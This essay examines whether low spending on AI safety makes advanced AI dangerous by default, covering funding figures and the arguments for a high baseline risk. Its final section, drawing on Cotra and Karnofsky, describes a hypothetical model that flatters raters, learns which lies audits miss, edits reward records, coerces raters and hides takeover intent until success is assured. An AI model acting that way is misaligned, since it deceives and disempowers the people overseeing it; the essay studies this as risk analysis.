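# Does low investment in AI safety research make advanced AI dangerous by default?

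## What does the argument claim, and what must be true for it to work?

AI safety research aims mainly to stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control, while capability research aims mainly to make them able to do more. Companies and governments spend much more on capability research than on safety research. Some researchers conclude from this gap that advanced AI is dangerous by default and that people should expect further progress in AI to do harm. Others regard that expectation as speculation, or think AI can become safe without a large research budget.

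Alignment, a narrower term than safety, means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Misalignment is the failure to do so. Safety research also covers misuse, because a perfectly aligned system could still help a terrorist who asked. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats alignment as the core of a wider safety effort and contrasts both with mainstream AI research, which aims at good average performance. Safety research has to bound the worst case. A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time is excellent by ordinary standards, but the failure that matters may be in the other 0.1%.

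The harm at issue is mainly existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe the worry that an AI with superhuman capacities could use them to achieve any kind of goal, and that some goals might require destroying humanity, on purpose or by accident.

"By default" causes more confusion than the other terms. It describes what happens if nobody makes a special effort, and it leaves open whether somebody will. The baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe if no one did any dedicated safety work, and AI is dangerous by default if that risk is high. Surgery is dangerous by default, but most operations go well because hospitals take elaborate precautions. People who worry about AI usually use the phrase this way. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*,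 Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) said it was not their job to predict a good or bad outcome, since intervening would be pointless if the outcome were predetermined.

### The four premises

In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Spending on AI safety research is very low.
2. The baseline risk is high.
3. Safety research can lower the risk, and nothing else will lower it enough.
4. Nobody will correct the shortfall in time.

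So people should expect progress in AI to do harm.

Premise 3 can fail in two ways. Research may not lower the risk, in which case a larger budget would not help and the small one is not what makes AI dangerous. Or something else, such as a law that keeps the most hazardous systems from being built, may lower the risk enough that the world can manage with little research. Ordinary product testing does not count as such an alternative, because firms do it anyway and the baseline already includes whatever safety it provides. If commercial engineering is enough to make AI safe, premise 2 fails instead.

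Premise 4 is about timing. Spending could be far too low today and adequate by the time anyone builds a system capable of catastrophe.

### What low spending shows by itself

Premise 1 is the easiest of the four to check, and on its own it proves nothing. A simple relation shows why:

risk = baseline risk × (1 − share of the risk that safety work removes)

Suppose a world spends almost nothing on safety, and its safety work removes 1% of the risk. If the baseline risk is 0.1%, the remaining risk is 0.099%. If the baseline risk is 30%, the remaining risk is 29.7%. The remaining risk is 300 times higher in the second case, even though spending is the same. An observer can infer from low spending that safety work has removed little of the risk, so the risk is still close to its baseline, but cannot infer what the baseline is.

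Even the inference that little of the risk has been removed depends on how much a given amount of safety spending lowers it. A small team with a tiny budget might find a method that removes nine-tenths of the risk, cutting it from 30% to 3%, and a large programme might achieve very little. Navaie ran a pilot study of ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. This is weak evidence, since the study covered only ten papers and had a single coder (the 95% interval for the true rate runs up to 27.8%), but it is a reason not to treat spending as a measure of how much risk has been removed. Safety work could even increase the risk if it produced a large capability spillover, meaning a gain in what AI can do that results from work done for safety.

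The value of safety research also depends on the baseline risk. Work that halves the risk cuts it by 15 percentage points if the baseline is 30%, but by only 0.05 points if the baseline is 0.1%. A low budget that would be reckless at 30% might be defensible at 0.1%, though not obviously, because a 0.1% chance of killing everyone alive still means about eight million expected deaths.

### Low compared with what?

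People who call spending on AI safety research low may mean that it is small in absolute terms, small compared with spending on capability research, or less than the problem requires. Only the third meaning supports the conclusion that advanced AI is dangerous by default. The first two get most of the attention because people can measure them, at least roughly.

Spending far less on AI safety than on AI development doesn't by itself show that there is too little safety work, just as a shipping line's spending on ships and lifeboats doesn't show whether it has enough lifeboats for its passengers. The amount of safety work needed is hard to estimate because it depends on how difficult the problem turns out to be and how much assurance society wants. Navaie notes that commercial aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but says no such number yet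 makes sense for alignment, which lacks accident statistics and well-defined failure modes.

The ratio is still informative if developers are racing, because safety research must then be finished before capability research produces advanced AI, and a lopsided ratio suggests that it won't be. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 of an arms race that might go to whichever competitor was most willing to trade safety for speed. In such a race, the ratio is a rough proxy for the need for more safety research, but it would be unreliable if the safety problem had a cheap solution or the race were slow.

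### Serious risk and harm on balance

The four premises, if true, establish that AI carries a serious risk. The conclusion that progress in AI is harmful is a stronger claim, and it requires weighing that risk against the benefits, which could be very large. Yudkowsky and colleagues, who wrote to warn about AI, expected that a well-designed system smarter than humans could help eradicate diseases and avert long-term nuclear risks.

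Let V be the gain if AI goes well and L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, both relative to a world in which AI stops advancing. With a remaining risk R, progress does harm on balance when

R × L > (1 − R) × V

At a risk of 30%, the expected loss outweighs the expected gain if the loss is more than about 2.3 times the gain. At 5%, the loss has to exceed 19 times the gain, and at 0.1% it has to exceed 999 times. Someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent may think the loss is that large, but someone who mainly counts people now alive, many of whom could benefit from better medicine, may not. The argument therefore needs a further premise about the size of the gains and losses, which its proponents often leave unstated.

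Even if the benefits of advanced AI outweighed its risks, that would not justify neglecting safety. Progress that is worth having at a 5% risk is worth more at a 1% risk, and there are usually options between developing AI at full speed and not developing it.

### How the argument developed

The early version of the argument was about the absence of safety work, with money a side issue. It appeared in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a small research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Writing in 2007, Yudkowsky said that the subject of "Friendly AI", his name for AI with reliably benevolent motives, was missing from the field altogether, "not just unpopular or unfunded". The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence",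 listed self-improving machines among its topics but did not mention safety. Fifty years later, Yudkowsky could name few exceptions to this omission, one of them a section in a standard textbook.

He counted any technology that adds computing power as a net negative, because better hardware lets people build AI with less understanding of how it works, and he saw no obvious reason why it should help them make AI friendly. He considered it acceptable to fail at both AI and safety or to succeed at both, but not to succeed at AI alone. He thought a sudden jump in machine intelligence was likely, though he admitted that he could not calculate its probability. Safety techniques would take years to develop, so he argued that they had to exist before the jump. He also admitted that AI has no actuarial record like the one astronomers have for asteroid strikes, and he thought this made the danger more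 worrying.

When Yudkowsky discusses money in the Bostrom and Cirkovic chapter, he judges funding by what safety work needs. He treated safety as a specific task that enough talent and funding in one place might complete, and remarked that raising a hundred million dollars, while hard, is vastly easier than changing world politics. Parts of the chapter are now out of date. Safety research now exists as a field, so premise 1 has become that there is too little of it. The point about hardware was also weaker than it looked, because capability could help safety even if there is no obvious reason to expect it. More capable systems might understand instructions better or do some of the safety research themselves.

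The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?". Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the central thesis as the claim that a superintelligence explosion, a runaway process that produces machines far beyond human ability, is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. The baseline risk is then the probability of an explosion multiplied by the probability that an unprepared-for explosion leads to catastrophe. A reader who puts these at 50% and 60% gets a contribution of 30% from this route. A reader who keeps the 60% but puts the explosion at 1% gets 0.6%, a fiftyfold difference that comes entirely from how likely each reader thinks an explosion is.

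An extract from Bostrom's book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, also bears on premise 4. In it, Bostrom imagines decades in which smarter cars and weapons cause fewer accidents, until everyone has learned that smarter AI is safer AI. But a system may behave well only while it is weak, in which case its good record reassures people just when they should be spending more on safety. The story shows how correction could fail to come, but it is not evidence that this will happen. Ten years later, a sceptical retrospective in Quillette (2024) granted that doom seems highly likely if one accepts Bostrom's premises, but rejected the premises as anthropomorphic.

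Bostrom's argument is only one way to argue for a high baseline. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) lists at least six arguments, and a person can believe any one of them without believing the others. Refuting one is therefore not enough to refute premise 2, and people who accept the conclusion may have very different reasons for it.

Flint (2021), in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, tried to find the least that one has to believe. The essay makes no assumption about whether AI systems will have goals or how fast they will improve, and proceeds in four steps:

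- AI deserves attention because it may produce the first powerful systems that do not need humans as working parts.
- It deserves concern because people will improve such systems piece by piece and so gain power quickly, and existential risk has risen with human power over the past ten thousand years.
- It calls for intervention because companies are rolling AI out at the pace that ordinary economic incentives would set, which suggests that nobody is coordinating on a safer one.
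- It permits action because the claim that nothing at all would help is very strong, and nobody understands AI development well enough to prove it.

The step from attention to concern serves as premise 2, and it relies on a single historical trend with exceptions that Flint acknowledges. The case for intervention supports premise 4. The case for action supports only a weak form of premise 3. It is reasonable to believe that some measure would help a little, but the spending argument requires research to help a lot. The essay never mentions safety budgets. If the world spent ten times as much on safety, Flint's reasons for concern would still stand until someone showed that the money had lowered the risk.

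### What each premise turns on

Critics reply that no AI system has ever caused an existential catastrophe, so any estimate of the baseline risk is a guess about systems that do not yet exist. They say a small safety budget does not make the expectation of harm any less speculative.

This objection targets premise 2, which also depends on why advanced AI would be dangerous without work to make it safe. Premise 1 depends on how much people spend on AI safety and what that spending is compared with. Premise 3 depends on whether AI could become safe without a large safety budget, and whether safety research makes AI systems measurably safer. Economic models of low safety spending and the history of other technologies bear mostly on premise 4, because both concern whether developers and governments correct a shortfall before or after the damage. Settling the dispute would require evidence about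 the baseline risk, the one quantity in the relation that can't be learned from budgets.

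## How much is spent on AI safety, and compared with what?

Developers, philanthropists and governments all pay for AI safety research. Developers probably spend the most, but outsiders know less about their spending than about that of the other two groups.

### What one developer has disclosed

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published estimates of how it divides its computing power (compute), one of the main costs of building AI. Safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

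According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic called the 6% conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen for dangerous uses. The company added that safety research seldom needs as much compute as training a frontier model.

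Safety's share of a company's research can differ a good deal depending on whether it is measured by headcount or by compute. Suppose 15% of a company's researchers work on safety, and each uses a third as much compute as a colleague in capability research. Safety then takes 5.6% of the research compute. Both figures are accurate, but the company's press office would probably cite the first and a critic the second.

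The estimate also covers only one week, and it relies on Anthropic's own measurements. The two news reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 described it as the safety share of the R&D that AI itself carries out, while EconoTimes described it as the share of all R&D compute that goes to AI-driven R&D. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to let outside evaluators monitor these numbers.

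Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that Anthropic explained its methods so that other leading developers could measure the same things. Regular disclosure was still only a proposal two months later, when *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how companies might do it. Without comparable figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, nobody can say whether 6% is typical. Anthropic presents itself as focused on safety, so its rivals may well devote less, but that is a guess.

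The 6% share can be roughly converted into money. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. The share that goes to R&D is less certain. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Li Gan (2026) cites one frontier developer's accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan's model assumes that R&D takes 55%. If the true figure for Anthropic is between 55% and 73%, its R&D compute costs $22 billion to $29 billion a year, and 6% of that is $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion. This estimate excludes salaries and extrapolates from one week in July to a whole year, so only its order of magnitude deserves much trust.

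### Philanthropy

Figures for donors are easier to find. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by Manifund, a platform that also makes grants, covers 13 funders as of 1 November 2026. Together they gave about $566 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Five of them account for most of both totals.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure rests on |
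|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion | Its allocation for all catastrophic risks, not AI alone |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | An extrapolation from $130 million of grants, some for biosecurity and young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down |
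| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit for all its causes, which include animal welfare |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Grants recommended in its main 2026 round, mostly on AI |

The 2026 column therefore includes plans as well as actual grants, and covers other causes as well as AI. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its grants by November.

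Some of the money may also be counted twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants and that Manifund lists separately. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and is among the backers of a newer fund, Lightcone Commons. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, so its total is largely other people's money. Manifund thinks the overlaps don't change the overall picture, and the known ones are small compared with $1.85 billion.

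A bigger problem is that the headline figure mixes AI with other causes. A stricter count for 2026 would include only documented commitments that clearly concern AI. Coefficient's main AI fund lists $241 million of grants so far this year. Three large grants missing from its database add about $240 million: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The Survival and Flourishing Fund adds $63 million, a little of it for other causes. The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety and governance work in Europe and Asia, had raised over $60 million by August. The sum is about $600 million, a third of the headline figure. The true total for the year is probably between the two, because many grants become public only months after funders make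 them.

Not all of this money goes to research. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", such as courses, events and careers advice. Jaan Tallinn, who started the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds with his own money, gives priority to efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits and liability laws. Such work may lower the risk, perhaps by more than research would, but it shouldn't be counted as research spending.

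### Governments

Public budgets are smaller. The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Congress gave the American counterpart about $10 million in 2024, and Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. These are founding budgets, and current spending may be higher.

The British institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that combines public and private money. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several of the philanthropists on Manifund's list, so adding up the budgets of governments, donors and companies separately would count part of the fund more than once. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised British researchers compute that it values at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents.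 That is $50 million a year, more than the whole Alignment Project. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on the interpretability, control and robustness of AI systems.

### What counts as safety work

Even a company with perfect records would have to decide which spending counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its users didn't want, but also makes it a better product. Computer security keeps criminals from stealing a model, which is also the company's most valuable asset. Some filters reduce a catastrophic risk by blocking instructions for making a biological weapon, but others, such as those that block obscene jokes, mainly protect the brand.

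Dean and Larsen illustrate the problem with an imaginary company that devotes 64% of its compute to capability R&D, 4% to R&D with little effect on capability, 4% to classifiers that check for misuse, and 21% to serving customers, while 7% stands idle. How much of this compute counts as safety spending depends heavily on how safety is defined.

On a narrow definition, safety is the R&D that hardly affects capability, assuming all of it is safety work:

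4 ÷ (64 + 4) = 5.9% of R&D compute

A wider definition adds the misuse classifiers to both sides of the ratio:

(4 + 4) ÷ (64 + 4 + 4) = 11.1%

Suppose now that a tenth of the capability R&D also makes the models safer. Counting that work as safety too gives:

(4 + 4 + 6.4) ÷ 72 = 20%

The narrow version falls to 4% if it is measured against all the company's compute, including what serves customers and what sits idle. So the company can report anything from 4% to 20% for the same week without misstating any measurement.

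People choose definitions for a purpose, and their choice raises or lowers the estimate of safety spending. Dean and Larsen want to slow AI progress by limiting capability research, so they count any work that helps capability as capability research, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, share that aim. They would rather label harmless work as capability research than let a company relabel capability research as something else, and they accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify work exactly. Both proposals will tend to understate the safety share, while a company that wants to look responsible has an incentive to overstate it.

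The narrow definition is better suited to the argument that AI is dangerous by default, though it is imperfect. The baseline risk already accounts for what firms would do anyway, which includes filters that protect the brand and security that any firm would buy to guard its property. Classifiers against biological weapons are harder to place, since a company might run them partly to avoid lawsuits. But the narrow definition excludes too much by leaving out all dual-purpose work, some of which may be among the most effective safety work. Anthropic's 6% is therefore better read as a lower bound on its safety share than as a central estimate.

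### From a few percent to one in thousands

What safety spending is compared with matters even more than how safety is defined. Much of the money in AI goes into buildings, chips and power, and research of any kind looks tiny beside that spending. The Signal, a newsletter, reported that Amazon had raised its capital spending for 2026 to $220 billion. Not all of that is for AI, but other companies are also building data centres on this scale.

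| Safety spending | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety compute, July 2026 | Its R&D compute | 1 in 17 |
| Anthropic's safety compute, July 2026 | All its compute, if R&D takes 55% to 73% | 1 in 30 to 1 in 23 |
| Expected philanthropy in 2026, $1.85 billion | Anthropic's compute, at $40 billion a year | 1 in 22 |
| Expected philanthropy in 2026, $1.85 billion | Amazon's capital spending in 2026 | 1 in 120 |
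| Documented philanthropy in 2026, $0.6 billion | Industry construction, if it is four times Amazon's | 1 in 1,500 |

The last row uses an assumed total for the industry, but it shows where ratios of one in thousands come from. These ratios compare the smallest defensible figure for safety, usually grants from charities, with the largest available figure for AI. They leave out what the developers themselves spend on safety, which at Anthropic alone may match all that the philanthropists expect to give. They also count data centres as if their whole purpose were to build more powerful AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers combined probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs existing models for customers or does other work that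 doesn't contribute to building a superhuman system.

The fairest comparison for safety research spending is with R&D spending, because the race is between safety research and capability research. The only published figure is 6% of R&D, and reasonable changes of definition might double or triple it. Spending on construction is also relevant, since a data centre built for customers this year can train a new model the next.

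### A fifth and a third

Developers and academics have proposed much larger shares. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning systems smarter than humans, and set up a team called Superalignment to do the work. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it the promised compute and had repeatedly turned down its requests.

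The pledge also covered only a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not a fifth of whatever it acquired later. Josh You's figures show OpenAI's spending on compute growing about threefold a year. If its stock of compute grew at the same pace, OpenAI could have kept the pledge in full while the promised amount fell to about 2% of its total compute after two years and less than 1% after three.

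A 2024 proposal avoids that problem because it applies to each year's budget. According to Gan, Bengio and co-authors wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI R&D money on safety and ethical use. "Ethical use" makes this a wide category, which may include work on fairness or privacy that has little to do with catastrophe. If Anthropic's share is 6%, the narrow figure, it would need five to six times as much safety compute within the same research budget to reach a third. If a wider definition gave it 11%, like the imaginary company, it would need three times as much.

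Spending less than a third on safety doesn't by itself prove that spending is inadequate. The fate of OpenAI's pledge is stronger evidence, because it suggests that safety teams can lose out when they compete for compute inside a company, even after a public promise. But this is only one case, and the team's leaders may have left for reasons besides compute.

### Critics who say the field has plenty

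Some critics think the shortage of AI safety funding is a myth. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has mapped the funding of organisations that warn about existential risk from AI and put the total at $2.9 billion. If the field has that much money, claims that it is neglected look odd.

The map's $2.9 billion total must cover several years, activities other than research, or both, because it is about five times what the funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025 and well above even the most generous figure for 2026. The same funders also pay for biosecurity, animal welfare, political advocacy, journalism and training courses, and money often passes through two or three organisations before anyone spends it. Such a total is a reasonable guide to how much influence a movement can buy, but a poor guide to how many people are working on alignment this year.

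Defenders of the field should nevertheless concede that Weiss-Blatt has a point. A cause expected to attract more than a billion dollars in a year isn't neglected, and some of its largest donors now seem to have more money than projects to fund. In September 2026 Coefficient called for founders to start new safety organisations, offering sums from $200,000 to more than $200 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main round but recommended $63 million.

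Many small AI safety projects fail to get funding. Manifund describes one new programme that received 581 applications for a total of $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but there was only enough money for 33. A fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off, paid for eight projects out of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Large donors can be looking for founders while small projects look for money, because assessing hundreds of small grants takes staff that most funders don't have. Coefficient has about 75 people working on AI safety, by Manifund's estimate, and most other funders have fewer than ten. An extra billion dollars would therefore not turn into safety research immediately, however safety spending compares with capability spending.

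Most of the money also comes from one funder, Coefficient, which supplied more than 70% of the 2025 total and accounts for over half of the sum expected for 2026. If its donors withdrew their support, most independent safety research would be short of money within a year or two. Researchers who depend on a single funder, or on the companies whose products they study, may also hesitate to publish findings that those backers would dislike.

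### Is "near zero" still accurate?

In absolute terms, "near zero" described spending on AI safety well in the field's early years, but it is now out of date. An often-quoted estimate put worldwide spending at about $9 million in 2017, which is less than the cost of three hours of Anthropic's compute at its 2026 rate. The 2025 total for philanthropy alone was about 60 times as large, and the sum expected for 2026 is about 200 times as large. The comparison is inexact because the 2017 estimate used its own definition of the field, but no choice of definition would reverse a change of this size.

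Spending on safety is still low relative to capability research, and developers' budgets have grown faster than donors'. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at about 90 times that rate by the third quarter of 2026. Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, whereas philanthropy for AI safety would slightly more than triple in 2026 if every plan on Manifund's list came true, and would barely grow if only the documented grants were counted. Independent research is therefore falling behind the systems it is supposed to study. Safety work inside the companies can keep pace only if they hold its share of spending steady, and one company's figure for a single week can't show whether they do.

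Premise 1 is true if it means that safety research receives a small fraction of what capability research receives, but false if it means that safety research receives almost nothing. Which reading matters depends on whether the work needed to make AI safe grows as AI advances. If the amount of work is roughly fixed, as Yudkowsky assumed when he imagined finishing it with enough talent and money in one place, then the growth in safety spending from millions to billions is very good news, and the ratio doesn't matter. If every new generation of models can fail in new ways, safety research has to grow along with capability research, and a 6% share may buy no more protection at $1 billion than it did at $10 million.

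## Why would advanced AI be dangerous unless someone works to make it safe?

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made a detailed case for a high baseline risk in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She set aside how companies and governments might respond to the danger and asked what would happen if developers took only basic precautions. She concluded that, under three assumptions, AI systems would more likely than not take control of the world from humanity.

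### Three assumptions

Cotra assumes that developers race to train the most powerful models they can and don't stop before those models could defeat all of humanity. She also assumes that one training method, which she calls human feedback on diverse tasks, is enough to produce such models. In this method, a company trains a single large model on many kinds of work, such as programming, forecasting and playing games, and rewards it according to human judgements and other measures of performance. Finally, she assumes that developers make only a "naive" safety effort, in which they work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious steps to prevent an AI takeover.

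She considers the assumption about training plausible. She adopts the other two as a starting point and doesn't predict that they will hold.

A naive effort can still be large. It includes hiring more thoughtful raters, giving the model clearer instructions, asking it to justify its choices, varying its training, tempting it to misbehave and penalising it when it does, and correcting rewards later found to be mistaken. Cotra expects these measures to stop most everyday misbehaviour, such as making prejudiced remarks or deleting a customer's code. Her starting point is therefore close to the baseline risk.

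She describes an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people working at computers. Magma then uses reinforcement learning, in which Alex attempts tasks and receives a score, called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

### Why training rewards looking good

Human raters can reward an AI only for what looks good to them, and they are sometimes wrong. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training an AI called Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would earn more reward by hiding the discovery than by reporting it.

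In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's manager at the time, compared two rules that a model might learn. One is to answer honestly. The other is to work out which answer the judge will think is correct and give that one. The two rules score equally on questions the judge gets right, but the second scores higher on questions the judge gets wrong.

Suppose Alex knows the answers to 100 questions. The rater is right about 95 of them and wrong about the other five, and gives one point for each answer that matches his beliefs. Alex would earn 95 points by answering honestly and 100 by giving the answers the rater believes.

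Magma could add audits, but Karnofsky doubts that this would solve the problem, because audits would train the model to please the auditors. Suppose a panel rechecks one answer in ten at random and knows the truth about four of the rater's five mistakes. The panel scores any lie it catches at −20 and restores the point to any honest answer it finds that the rater marked down.

| What Alex does | Score without audits | Expected score with audits |
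|---|---|---|
| Always answers honestly | 95 | 95.4 |
| Always says what the rater believes | 100 | 91.6 |
| Says what the rater believes, unless the panel would know better | 100 | 96.4 |

The audits make crude flattery score worse than honesty and cut the advantage of the best dishonest rule from five points to one. But that rule still scores higher than honesty, and to follow it Alex has to learn which lies the panel will miss. Even if the panel were never wrong, honesty would only match that rule's score, and as Cotra points out, training would then favor neither.

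One objection is that honesty is the simpler rule, and that training may settle on it if it scores almost as well. Karnofsky replies that honesty is less simple than it sounds when questions involve values and judgement. People want the model to behave as they would wish if they understood everything it does, which may be harder to learn than giving them what they reward. Cotra adds that training powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist is unlikely to be too weak to find a strategy that reliably scores higher. These replies are most convincing when raters make many mistakes. If flattery earns only one extra point in a hundred, habits of honesty formed early in training might well survive.

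### Why a capable model would learn to do it

A weak model can't exploit its raters' mistakes, because it would have to know that it is in training, who rates it and what they believe. Cotra calls this knowledge situational awareness. In her scenario, the company Magma would teach its model Alex much of it on purpose. An assistant is more useful if it understands people, and a model that does machine-learning research has to understand how developers train models like itself. She compares Alex to a student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the marks.

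Alex would then "play the training game", doing whatever earns the most reward and being honest when honesty is rewarded. This is not necessarily dangerous, since employees and politicians do much the same, but it becomes dangerous when the people who give out the rewards lose control of those rewards.

### From flattery to takeover

In Cotra's story, Magma releases hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to do research. The copies work much faster than people and use some of their results to make better chips and more copies. Before long, Magma's staff can't follow the details, and they reward Alex according to rough signs of success such as profits.

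At some point Alex could get higher rewards by seizing control of them than by continuing to please people. It could edit the records in the data centre, force the raters to enter high scores or give them false reports. It would then have to stop anyone from reversing what it had done. Cotra stresses that Alex would be applying what it had learned to a new situation, and that its training would not have broken down. A model that is better at adapting would therefore be more dangerous.

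Alex might end up wanting something other than reward. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want money, prestige and sex, and invented birth control. Cotra expects that most goals Alex might acquire would be easier to achieve without human supervision. Alex could come to want to help people, but the rewards in training would not have favoured that goal, because it would have had to produce the same flattery as any other.

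If Magma caught Alex in a failed takeover attempt, the obvious response would be to penalise Alex heavily. Alex might then learn not to attempt a takeover, or it might learn to wait until one would succeed, and Magma would see good behaviour in both cases.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this argument moves too quickly from small faults to enormous ones. A system that cared slightly too much about green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The examples researchers usually cite, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys when it should have been opening chests, often involve very simple systems. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

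The refusal shows that the model could predict what people would want it to say, but it is weak evidence of what a more powerful model would do, because Alex would give the same answer. Thorstad is still right that someone who predicts catastrophe has to explain why a small fault would grow into one. Cotra's explanation depends on Alex gaining enough power to make takeover its best strategy. Researchers can't safely reproduce that situation in a laboratory, so experiments on misbehaving models can test only the earlier steps.

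### Intelligence does not guarantee good goals

People often respond that a superhuman mind would be wise enough to act morally, and Yudkowsky once agreed. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he and two co-founders set up what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed it would also be more moral than humans. He later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

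He came to hold what is now known as the orthogonality thesis. In Bostrom's formulation, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, gives the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to be winning.

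It is easy to read too much into the thesis, which is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Carlsmith notes that intelligence and good goals could still go together in practice, for instance because developers train for both. The thesis is a reason not to count on intelligence alone to give an AI good goals, but it doesn't show that training will produce bad ones.

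### Power is useful for most goals

The other supporting thesis, instrumental convergence, is that many different goals give an agent the same reasons to stay switched on, acquire resources and keep others from changing its goals. An AI with the goal of curing cancer and an AI with the goal of making paperclips would both get less done if someone switched them off. Carlsmith mentions an OpenAI experiment in which AI players learned hide-and-seek in a simulated room. OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but they learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps because this helped them win.

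Alexander Turner and colleagues put the idea into mathematics in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room that offers three other states, and it then stays forever in the available state it values most. If the values of the four states are random, each state is equally likely to rank highest, so three-quarters of such agents would enter the room rather than switch off.

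In reply, Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large, closed network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. If the network has nine states and the room has three, three-quarters of random agents will choose to count sheep. Developers would then have an easy way to neutralise a dangerous AI. If a sensible agent would instead treat all nine states as a single outcome, we can learn little from the number of states about how it would respond to being switched off.

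Thorstad also separates three claims that people often merge: that power would help an agent, that the agent will seek it, and that the agent will seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Cotra has a partial answer to this. She argues that people wouldn't have to be psychopaths to revolt against a group that controlled and reshaped them at will, and that Alex would be in a similar position. Her comparison works only if Alex's interests conflict with its controllers', which is part of what she has to prove.

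In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replied to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper and defended a limited form of the thesis. He defines power by the range of outcomes, including gambles between them, that an agent can bring about. Agents with random goals tend to prefer a wider range, but often nobody can say which of two options gives more power.

Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half and leaves the others at a sixth each. An agent that likes every outcome except one would choose the first option, which guarantees a good result, over the second, which gives it five chances in six. An agent that likes only one outcome would choose the second option, because a half is better than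 a third. The choice depends on the agent's goals, so we can't predict it from a general appetite for power.

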